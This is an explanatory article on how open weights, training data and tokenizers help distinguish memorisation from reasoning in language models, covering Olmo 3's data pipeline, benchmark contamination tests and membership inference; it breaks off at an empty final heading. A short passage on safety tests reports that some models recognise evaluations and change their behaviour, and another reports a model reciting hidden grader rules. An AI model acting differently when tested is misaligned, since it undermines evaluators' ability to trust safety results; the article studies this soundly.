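# What open weights, training data and tokenizers reveal about how language models work

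## What is released with a language model, and what do memorising and reasoning mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. Given a passage, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the passage produces an answer, an essay or a piece of code. The probabilities come from training on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, rather than from rules written by programmers. When a model answers correctly, it may have reproduced an answer from its training text or worked the answer out, and the output is often the same either way. How well an outsider can tell which happened depends on what the developer has published besides the model's answers.

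### How a model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the work of building a language model into data curation, a first stage of training (pre-training) and a second stage (post-training, or fine-tuning). The Olmo 3 models are a good example because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released them in November 2025 with nearly everything used to make them.

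In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built their training data starting from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters removed spam, adult pages, pages that were too short or too repetitive and everything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies (such as the same article under a different header) cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass thinned out long strings that kept recurring. With academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia added, the pool came to 9.31 trillion tokens. The team then drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from the pool, sampling some sources more heavily than others. Code takes up 137 billion tokens in the pool but 409 billion in the mix, so the average code file occurs about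 three times in the mix.

A separate program, the tokenizer, then converts the text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a body of text before they train the model. Ettinger and colleagues reused the tokenizer of the previous Olmo generation, which derives from cl100k, published by OpenAI.

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was trained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and the second on long documents. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Instructions and worked reasoning were deliberately included in the first of the shorter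 stages, so a model can be trained on exam-like material well before fine-tuning.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it to do so. Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned in three steps: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

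Each stage leaves something behind that a developer can publish or keep.

| Stage | What it leaves behind | What Ai2 published for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering text | Source texts, the final mix, filtering code | The 9-trillion-token pool, the training mix, a sample of about 150 billion tokens for smaller budgets, tools for removing duplicates and test questions |
| Building the tokenizer | A vocabulary and rules for cutting text | The tokenizer inherited from OLMo 2 |
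| Pre-training | Final weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way), code, logs | All of these for models of 7 and 32 billion weights, plus the data for the two shorter stages |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, preference pairs, practice problems, further weights | Separate datasets for each of the three steps, and the weights after each |

A release like this makes a model "fully open". If the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data private, the model is only "open-weight". In the release announced in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 made every dataset available to download without licence restrictions and added OlmoTrace, a tool that searches the training text for parts of a model's answer.

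The published mixes, however, are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, according to Ettinger and colleagues, though they contain every token the models trained on. The release also doesn't let anyone prove that this data, and only this data, produced these weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, attribute this to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. Someone who follows the recipe faithfully therefore ends up with slightly different weights, and cannot tell whether rounding or a few undisclosed documents caused the difference. The paper's model, Open-1B, fixes the order of every operation so that anyone can replay a single training step and check it bit for bit. For questions about memorisation, the lack of proof matters mainly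 if one suspects the developer of leaving out data.

### Levels of access

Donaghy and colleagues sort models into three tiers: closed, open-weight and open source. A finer scale is more useful for telling recall from computation, because each additional item released allows a different kind of check.

1. Answers only, also called black-box access. Anyone who queries Claude Opus or Gemini through the developer's interface sees the text that comes back and no internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations.
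2. Answers with token probabilities. Here the interface returns, next to the word "Paris", the probability the model gave it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls this grey-box access; *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term more broadly, for partial access to internal states as well. The gain is that an evaluator can read off how likely an answer was instead of asking the same question hundreds of times and counting.
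3. The tokenizer. OpenAI's cl100k is an example of a developer publishing this one part while the models built on it stay closed.
4. The weights. Anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek models, run them, record what happens inside and change it. The tokenizer and the probabilities come with them.
5. The full training corpus. The Swiss model Apertus and Stanford's Marin come with theirs, so a researcher can search for a test question in the text the model learned from.
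6. Checkpoints and fine-tuning data. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, is the classic case for checkpoints: as Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, recalls, researchers have used them to study how models memorise. OLMo 2 came with thousands, according to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Olmo 3 has both the checkpoints and the fine-tuning data.

The list is ordered for convenience. A developer can publish a tokenizer but withhold probabilities, or publish fine-tuning data but withhold the corpus. Most of the strongest models are near the top of the list, where outsiders can see the least.

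### Memorising, recalling, generalising

"Memorised" covers several things that are worth keeping apart.

Verbatim memorisation is the narrowest kind of memorisation, in which the model can reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word. It is also the easiest to test when the corpus is public. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 the first 64 tokens of passages from its training data, let it pick the most probable token at every step, and checked whether its next 48 tokens matched the original.

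A model can recall a fact from its training data without reproducing any particular wording. For example, it can answer that Paris is the capital of France even if neither the question nor the answer appeared in the data in those words.

Recall of a procedure is looser still. The slope of a line through two points is the difference in height divided by the difference in width, and a model that has learned this can apply it to any pair of points. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere. They found that training documents influencing the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others, whereas largely separate sets of documents influenced the answers to different factual questions.

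Generalisation means success on cases that were not in the training data. Applying a known procedure to new numbers counts, and so would finding a procedure that no training document contains, which is a much stronger achievement. Reasoning here means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the model puts together for the case at hand, though the steps may well be memorised. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model might have memorised the answer "Austin" to that exact question. Or it might reason by combining two memorised facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

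### One sum, several routes

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) argues against the view in older learning theory that memorisation is the opposite of generalisation, a sign that a model has fitted noise and missed the pattern. A small sum shows why that view is too simple.

A model that correctly answers 36 + 59 could have memorised the result, because the string "36 + 59 = 95" occurs somewhere in the trillions of tokens it was trained on. It could also have memorised the school method: 6 and 9 make 15, write 5, carry 1, then 3 and 5 and 1 make 9. Or it could take a shortcut, estimating that the sum is in the nineties and working out that the last digit is 5, which leaves only 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found something close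 to the shortcut: one path estimates the size of the sum, a second works out the last digit, and the two combine. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, so asking a model is not much help in finding out which method it used.

Other models use messier shortcuts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of four language models and found that a "bag of heuristics" did most of the arithmetic. For 226 − 68, one unit in the network becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more probable. Other units respond to other patterns, and their small effects add up to make 158 the most probable answer. The paper concludes that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor recall memorised answers.

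The second half of that is debatable, because each little rule is itself something the model stored. But the school method also relies on stored results, since people recall that 6 + 9 = 15 rather than working it out as they carry. Merullo and colleagues make the same point about logic and arithmetic generally, arguing that the inference may be new while the rules and starting points come from memory. They place verbatim recitation at one end of a range and reasoning from scratch at the other, with facts and arithmetic in between. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised noisy training examples and found that the components behind general solutions appeared to be a subset of those behind the memorised ones. In that experiment, the models memorised by building on the components they used to generalise.

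### A working test

Even if there is no clear line between memorising and reasoning, we can still ask whether a model would succeed on a particular item if it had never seen that item or a close copy of it.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the first half of this question into a measurement:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'),x)]$$

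Here x is a document, S and S′ are random subsets of the corpus with and without it, A is the training procedure, and M is the share of tokens in x that the trained model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The formula is the average accuracy on x of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. For each of three text collections, the team trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300, so the team could use the same 400 models to score every document in the collection. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still starts from the same definition.

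An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A stock-market notice, one of many from the same template, scored 0.04. The models may predict such a notice very well, but it still scores low because removing one copy from the corpus changes little when near-identical notices remain. The question above includes the words "or a close copy" because without them, the most heavily repeated text on the web would count as not memorised. Scores are also low for text so garbled that even the models trained on it could not learn it.

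The amount of training data one would have to remove before a model loses an ability is a rough measure of how far that ability is from rote memorisation. To prevent a model from reciting a passage verbatim, one would only have to remove the passage and its duplicates. To prevent it from knowing the capital of France, one would have to remove every statement of that fact, however it was worded. A model that knows how to add could still answer 36 + 59 if every occurrence of that sum were removed. To make it fail, one would have to remove worked additions of all kinds.

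A model can pass this test with a bag of heuristics. Such a model gets 226 − 68 right whether or not that sum was in the training text, but it doesn't use the subtraction taught at school. Distinguishing a method from a shortcut takes other evidence, from harder inputs or from inside the weights. The test is also impractical for large models. Retraining a model of 112 million weights 400 times is feasible, but repeating Olmo 3's 47 days of training for each doubtful answer is not. Most of the practical methods for large models therefore try to estimate the answer to the counterfactual question without running the experiment.

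### What depends on the answer

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to score models, are the most obvious case. A high score traditionally counted as evidence of generalisation because testers had kept the questions out of the training data. Ruis and colleagues point out that with trillions of training tokens this separation no longer holds for many common benchmarks, and that rephrased questions can affect scores yet escape filters that look for matching strings of words. A high score may then reflect the model's exposure to the questions during training. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) mentions a study by Arb Research and several universities in which paraphrased benchmark questions in Olmo 3's training data inflated the model's apparent progress.

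How a model reaches an answer also determines where it will go wrong. A model that has memorised a table of sums fails on any sum missing from the table. One that uses the school method should also handle longer numbers. One that uses a set of heuristics will fail wherever too few of them apply, and those cases are hard to predict from a list of correct answers. For a date, a dosage or a legal citation, recall is what one wants, and the danger is that the model will make up something plausible instead.

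Safety tests have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with something dangerous, using prompts that have been on the web for a year, and the model refuses. It may have learned to refuse such requests in general, or only to refuse those prompts. The refusal is reassuring about requests in new words only if the model learned the general rule. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response. A model could plausibly recognise an evaluation because it had seen the test in training, though there are surely other ways.

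## What can a model's answers alone show?

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and outsiders can see nothing but its answers. Let c be the share of questions whose answers it has memorised and always gets right, and let g be its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,g$$

A benchmark score alone can't separate memorisation from ability. A model that has memorised nothing and can solve 80% of the questions scores 80%. A model also scores 80% if it has memorised half the test and can solve 60% of the rest (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8), or if it has memorised 80% of the test and can solve nothing else. A longer benchmark doesn't help, because the score still gives only one equation with two unknowns, the share of the test memorised and the share of the rest the model can solve.

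A new test of equal difficulty that the model cannot have seen would measure g directly, and c could then be calculated from the old score. The first model would score 80% again and the second only 60%. The gap between the old score and the new one is c(1 − g), so memorisation produces a smaller gap in a better model. A model that solves 60% of new questions gains 40 points from memorising the whole of the old test, but one that solves 95% gains only 5. A small gap at the top of a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised the test, though it is good evidence that the model could score well without memorising it.

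It is hard to make test questions equally difficult and to ensure that a model cannot have seen a particular question before. Most disputes about the experiments below are about one of these two problems.

### Changing the names and numbers

The easiest way to get a new question is to alter an old one. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 variants. In another version, they added an irrelevant remark. In one question, for example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average"; two of the models subtracted those five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models tested.

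| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

The paper suggested leaked test questions as one explanation for the drops in the middle column, and its broader hypothesis was that language models match patterns from training and don't reason logically. A leak could plausibly explain the drops for Gemma and Phi-2, but GPT-4o's score hardly dropped, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. The numbers in the last column are more dramatic, but they aren't evidence of a leak. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has learned a bad habit, perhaps of using every number in a word problem. That is a real failure to generalise, and it would look the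 same whether or not GSM8K was in the training data.

Even the results in the middle column are less certain than they look. A model that finds a question hard will probably find most of its fifty variants hard too, so the variants can't be treated as independent questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20, tested individually, showed a significant drop. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant in 4 of those 8. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble calculating, perhaps partly because of how a tokenizer splits long numbers. Gemma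 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learnt in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results lose significance under a test that other critics prefer, though they don't accept that test's assumptions.

So a drop may only mean that the new item is harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints as well as its wording. For example, an equation that factorised neatly with the old numbers may no longer do so with the new ones.

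A model whose score does not drop may still be relying on memory. The GSM-Symbolic templates are online, and a later model may have trained on other fillings of the same template, or on reworded copies of the original question. It may also have memorised the method rather than the answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tries to detect this by making two kinds of edit to competition problems. Simple edits leave the original method working. Hard edits change the wording about as little, but the original method no longer works, so a model that has only memorised the method passes the simple version and fails the hard one. The hard versions also require more difficult mathematics, however, so a drop may again reflect difficulty rather than memorisation.

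Recent models still do worse when programming questions are altered. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE is a set of 113 long software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit leaks. A newer benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them and updates the grading to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the altered one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are large for strong models. In 2024, GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point on questions with new names and numbers. Some of the drop on MaxxBench may be due to extra requirements, though, which can make a programming task harder for anyone.

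### Writing new questions to match

Writing questions from scratch avoids the trouble with templates, provided the writers can match the difficulty of the old test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. They removed problems that failed a quality audit or on which a second solver disagreed with the first, then removed more until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k, which the team kept private.

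They then used people to check whether the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest gaps scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or none. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K itself, which suggests that memorisation contributed to the gaps, not just some unnoticed difference between the tests. But models with a gap could still solve problems they hadn't memorised. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k and still solved more than half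 of the new problems.

The strongest models may have shown no gap because they reasoned well enough not to need the leaked answers, or because their developers were better at keeping the test out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one model. The formula above also supports this explanation, since a model that solves 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from a leak. GSM1k therefore gives a good estimate of g for these models but almost no information about c.

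Models can score much higher on a public benchmark than on a carefully matched private one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with a private version of a public question-answering benchmark. The private version had to pass four statistical checks that it was indistinguishable from the original, but some of the 20 models still scored up to 16 points higher on the public one.

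More recent benchmarks often come with a private half from the start. The results are mixed:

- *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private questions. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public half.
- *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Here the public scores ranged from 0.8 points below the private ones to 9.6 above. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points better on the public half, Google's 5.2 and Anthropic's 4.8.

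Nearly every model scores higher on the public half of MCP-Atlas, which could be because that half is a little easier. That alone wouldn't explain why the gap is larger for OpenAI's models than for the others. But with so few models per developer, *MCP-Atlas* treats the difference as a reason to look further, not as evidence of a leak.

### Changing the rules

A model could do well on entirely new questions because it has practised that type of question a great deal. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested for this by keeping the method the same and changing a convention it relies on. For example, 27 + 15 is 42 in ordinary base 10. In base 9, where one carries at nine, 7 and 5 make 13 (one nine and three units), so one writes 3, carries 1 and gets 43. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, though perhaps a little slowly.

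GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. When asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90% of the time, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. The study included 11 tasks with changed rules, among them chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8% under the new numbering. All four models in the study did consistently worse under changed rules, though usually better than chance.

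GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%). Familiarity explains this pattern, because programmers use bases 8 and 16 all the time. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 could be considered harder than base 10 because its sums have slightly more digits on average, but sums in base 8 are longer still. The test can also be too lenient, since some of the "changed" rules were surely in the training data, and the gap might have been wider on truly unfamiliar ones.

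In the paper, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% after it was given 16 worked examples. The lower figure measured what the model did by default, and much of the missing ability was either already there or easy to pick up from the prompt. *MatheMagic* (2025) got less encouraging results from smaller models. It changed the rules of arithmetic and counted how often models gave the answer that was correct under the normal rules. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights partly adapted as it saw more examples, but it still fell back on ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain. Both papers tested models that are now old, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones.

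### Waiting for new questions

Mathematics contests produce hard, carefully vetted questions every year, and a model that existed before a contest cannot have trained on them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) runs models on new contests within hours or days of each contest.

They used it to look for leaks in older contests too. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Some years are harder than others, so the team compared the models with human contestants. If people at a given rank scored about the same in 2024 and 2025, a model should as well. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest. One would expect this pattern if the 2024 AIME problems had been copied all over the web and the HMMT problems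 hadn't.

GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four 2025 math competitions. It scored 95.0% on the AIME, against 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants. But GPT-5 came out after those contests, and the MathArena leaderboard marks such scores as at risk of contamination. Even a new contest can include problems that aren't new. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME problems for 2025, mostly easy ones, were already online in a similar form.

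A comparison of old and new questions is hard to interpret without human results on the same questions. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model whose training data ended in July 2024. It solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems rather than lost recall, because the model correctly answered every 2025 problem on which its reasoning reached a conclusion, but reached one less often. That is suggestive, but a model might also reach a conclusion more often on problems it half remembers. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on contest problems from before its cut-off than on later ones. The advantage was consistent for the International Mathematical Olympiad but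 mixed or reversed for two other contests. Having seen old problems in training wouldn't make a model worse at them, so differences in difficulty must account for some of this.

### Watching for the old answer

Everything so far depends on a difference between two scores, but the content of a single answer is sometimes more informative. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes one number in a question that a model has already answered correctly. If the new question is merely harder, the model may give any of many wrong answers, so if it gives the answer to the original question, it has probably recalled it.

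One such case, found in 2026, involves Terminal-Bench, which gives AI agents computer tasks and grades them with hidden tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker report that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from those tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 still followed the old rule.

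Other matches are weaker evidence. In one task, which asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbooks on harmony give standard ranges for the four voices, so this could be ordinary knowledge of music. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deleted the question from word problems and found that models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40% of the time. The models may have recalled the problems, but they may also have guessed the missing question. If a problem says that Anna has 12 apples and eats 3, most people would guess that it asks how many are left.

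Reciting whole test questions is stronger evidence that a model saw the test in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out more questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. A related check, in which the model completes a question from its first half, leaves more room for guessing.

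The paper then recalculated the scores, marking every recited question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. These adjusted scores are not estimates of g, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21, but only about 20% of the questions could still earn credit, so the model correctly answered about 86% of the questions it hadn't recited. That figure may still overstate its ability, since it could have memorised questions that it never wrote out.

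### Problems nobody had solved

If no one has ever solved a problem, there is no solution to memorise. In the formula, c is therefore zero for that problem, and researchers can know this without seeing the training data. However, it is hard to establish that no one had solved the problem.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI, it lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. In October 2025 word spread that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom objected that the model had only found existing solutions in published papers. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, so the literature search was still useful.

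Later AI solutions have included original proofs. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got a solution to an Erdős problem from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. World-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed. It seems unlikely that the model reproduced the proof from its training data, unless the proof was in a paper that all of those experts had overlooked.

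An AI proof of Erdős problem 281 was first recorded with no earlier solution known, but someone later found one. When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can verify every step, which settles whether the proof is correct but not whether it is new. The best evidence that a proof is new is that many specialists wanted a solution and none of them knew of one, so a famous problem makes a better test than an obscure one.

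Many of the AI solutions to Erdős problems combine existing theorems. The model may have memorised each theorem, and even the trick for combining them from a paper on a related problem. Human mathematicians work like this too, and few would call it recitation. But solving an open problem only rules out that the model recalled the whole answer. To find out how far the proof departs from what the model had read, one has to examine the training data.

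One success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI points out that people announce the problems AI solves but not the ones it fails to solve, and that they often leave out how many attempts it took and how much a mathematician helped. A single new proof is enough to refute the claim that models can only repeat answers they have seen, but estimating g for research mathematics would require a fixed list of open problems and a count of every attempt.

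## Can one tell whether a text was in the training data without seeing the data?

Most developers keep their training data private, but training leaves a trace in the model, which should find a passage it trained on slightly easier to predict than a similar passage it didn't. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a given text was in the training data. It requires token probabilities or the weights. (One can also attempt it on a tokenizer, using only its vocabulary.)

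### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the loss, the model's average surprise per token:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here x is a text of n tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token given the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a few unexpected words can account for most of the loss of a short passage.

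Another common score, Min-K%, averages the surprise over only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, which is a fifth of them when k = 20. Words like "of" and "the" are easy to predict in any text, but an unusual surname or number is hard to predict unless the model was trained on the passage.

A low loss doesn't prove much by itself, because some texts are easy for any model. A legal disclaimer that wasn't in the training data may well have a lower loss than a poem that was. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, also tested three scores meant to correct for this. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, one divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and one compares the loss with that of slightly altered copies of the text.

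To test a score, researchers apply it to texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know weren't (non-members), then measure how well it separates the two groups. They usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member, by that score, than a randomly chosen non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

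Someone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a test also needs to know how often the accusation would be wrong, which the AUC doesn't measure. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful. To calculate it, one sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it flags, which would also be 1% if the score were no better than chance.

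### Why the early successes collapsed

The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, but not on its test portion. Duan and colleagues took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, so both groups came from the same sources and years. They tried five scores on models of up to 12 billion weights, and no AUC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, the AUC was 0.516 for the loss, 0.517 for Min-K% and 0.579 for the best of the five scores.

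One reason is that a large model is typically trained on a great many documents, about once each. When Duan and colleagues tested models that had been trained on their data several times, the AUC rose with the number of passes. Another reason is that non-members share text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data.

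This blurriness makes leaked test questions harder to detect. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data, replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, and scored the altered texts. With the threshold set to flag 10% of true non-members, the two scores they tried flagged only 2 to 8% of the altered members. Presumably the scores would also usually miss a test question if the training data contained a lightly reworded version of it.

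Earlier papers had nevertheless reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. Many took their members from before the model's cut-off date and their non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues tested the effect of this by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members. The best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, with no change to the model itself.

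Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built simple classifiers that used only the texts and not the model. These did better than the best published attack on all eight published test sets they tried. The most striking case is WikiMIA, which has Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best attack caught 43.2% of the members. Guessing "member" whenever a text contained no date later than 2022 caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words occurred caught 94.7%.

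Choosing members and non-members from closer dates reduces the difference between them but doesn't remove it. One of the eight sets compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term from a conference with a March deadline. On this set, the classifier scored 2.7% and the best attack 2.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, so neither was much better than guessing. Some of the attacks may detect a real trace of training, but the test set can't show this if a classifier can do as well without using the model.

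### A recent example

The same mistake is still easy to make. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wanted to check that Olmo 3 had learned certain scientific claims in pre-training. They wrote questions about papers in Dolma, a corpus used for the Olmo models, and compared them with 97 items based on papers from 2025. The average loss was 0.24 on the Dolma items and 3.88 on the newer ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 79% and 2%. The Dolma items also scored higher on a version of Min-K% in which higher means more predictable (0.73 against 0.47). They took this as evidence that the model had encountered the Dolma content in pre-training.

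The computer science papers from Dolma date from 2018 to 2022, so the two groups differ by date, much as in WikiMIA. A second difference, in how the questions were selected, may matter more. The team kept only the Dolma questions that Olmo 3 itself answered correctly or nearly so, and the paper reports no such filter for the 2025 items. Questions that a model answers correctly tend to have a low loss whether it has memorized the paper or is guessing well, and some of these questions are easy to guess. For example, one question is what happens when a multilingual model is fine-tuned on English job titles. It gets better in English and worse in other languages, as most people in the field would expect.

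The form of the question matters too. Most of the dataset consists of multiple-choice, true-or-false and similar items. When the team asked open-ended questions about 50 of the computer science claims, the average loss was 1.39. In the matched comparisons on the Pile, members and non-members were barely distinguishable, so a gap as wide as that between 0.24 and 3.88 is a reason to suspect the comparison.

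Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't definitively separate memorisation from generalisation. Scoring both groups with a model that had trained on neither would be a useful control. Any difference between the groups in that model's scores must come from the data, so only the amount by which the tested model's difference exceeds it counts as evidence of training. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this control for models that work on tables of data. For Olmo 3, it would be easier to search the training text for the papers, which anyone can do.

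### Stronger attacks

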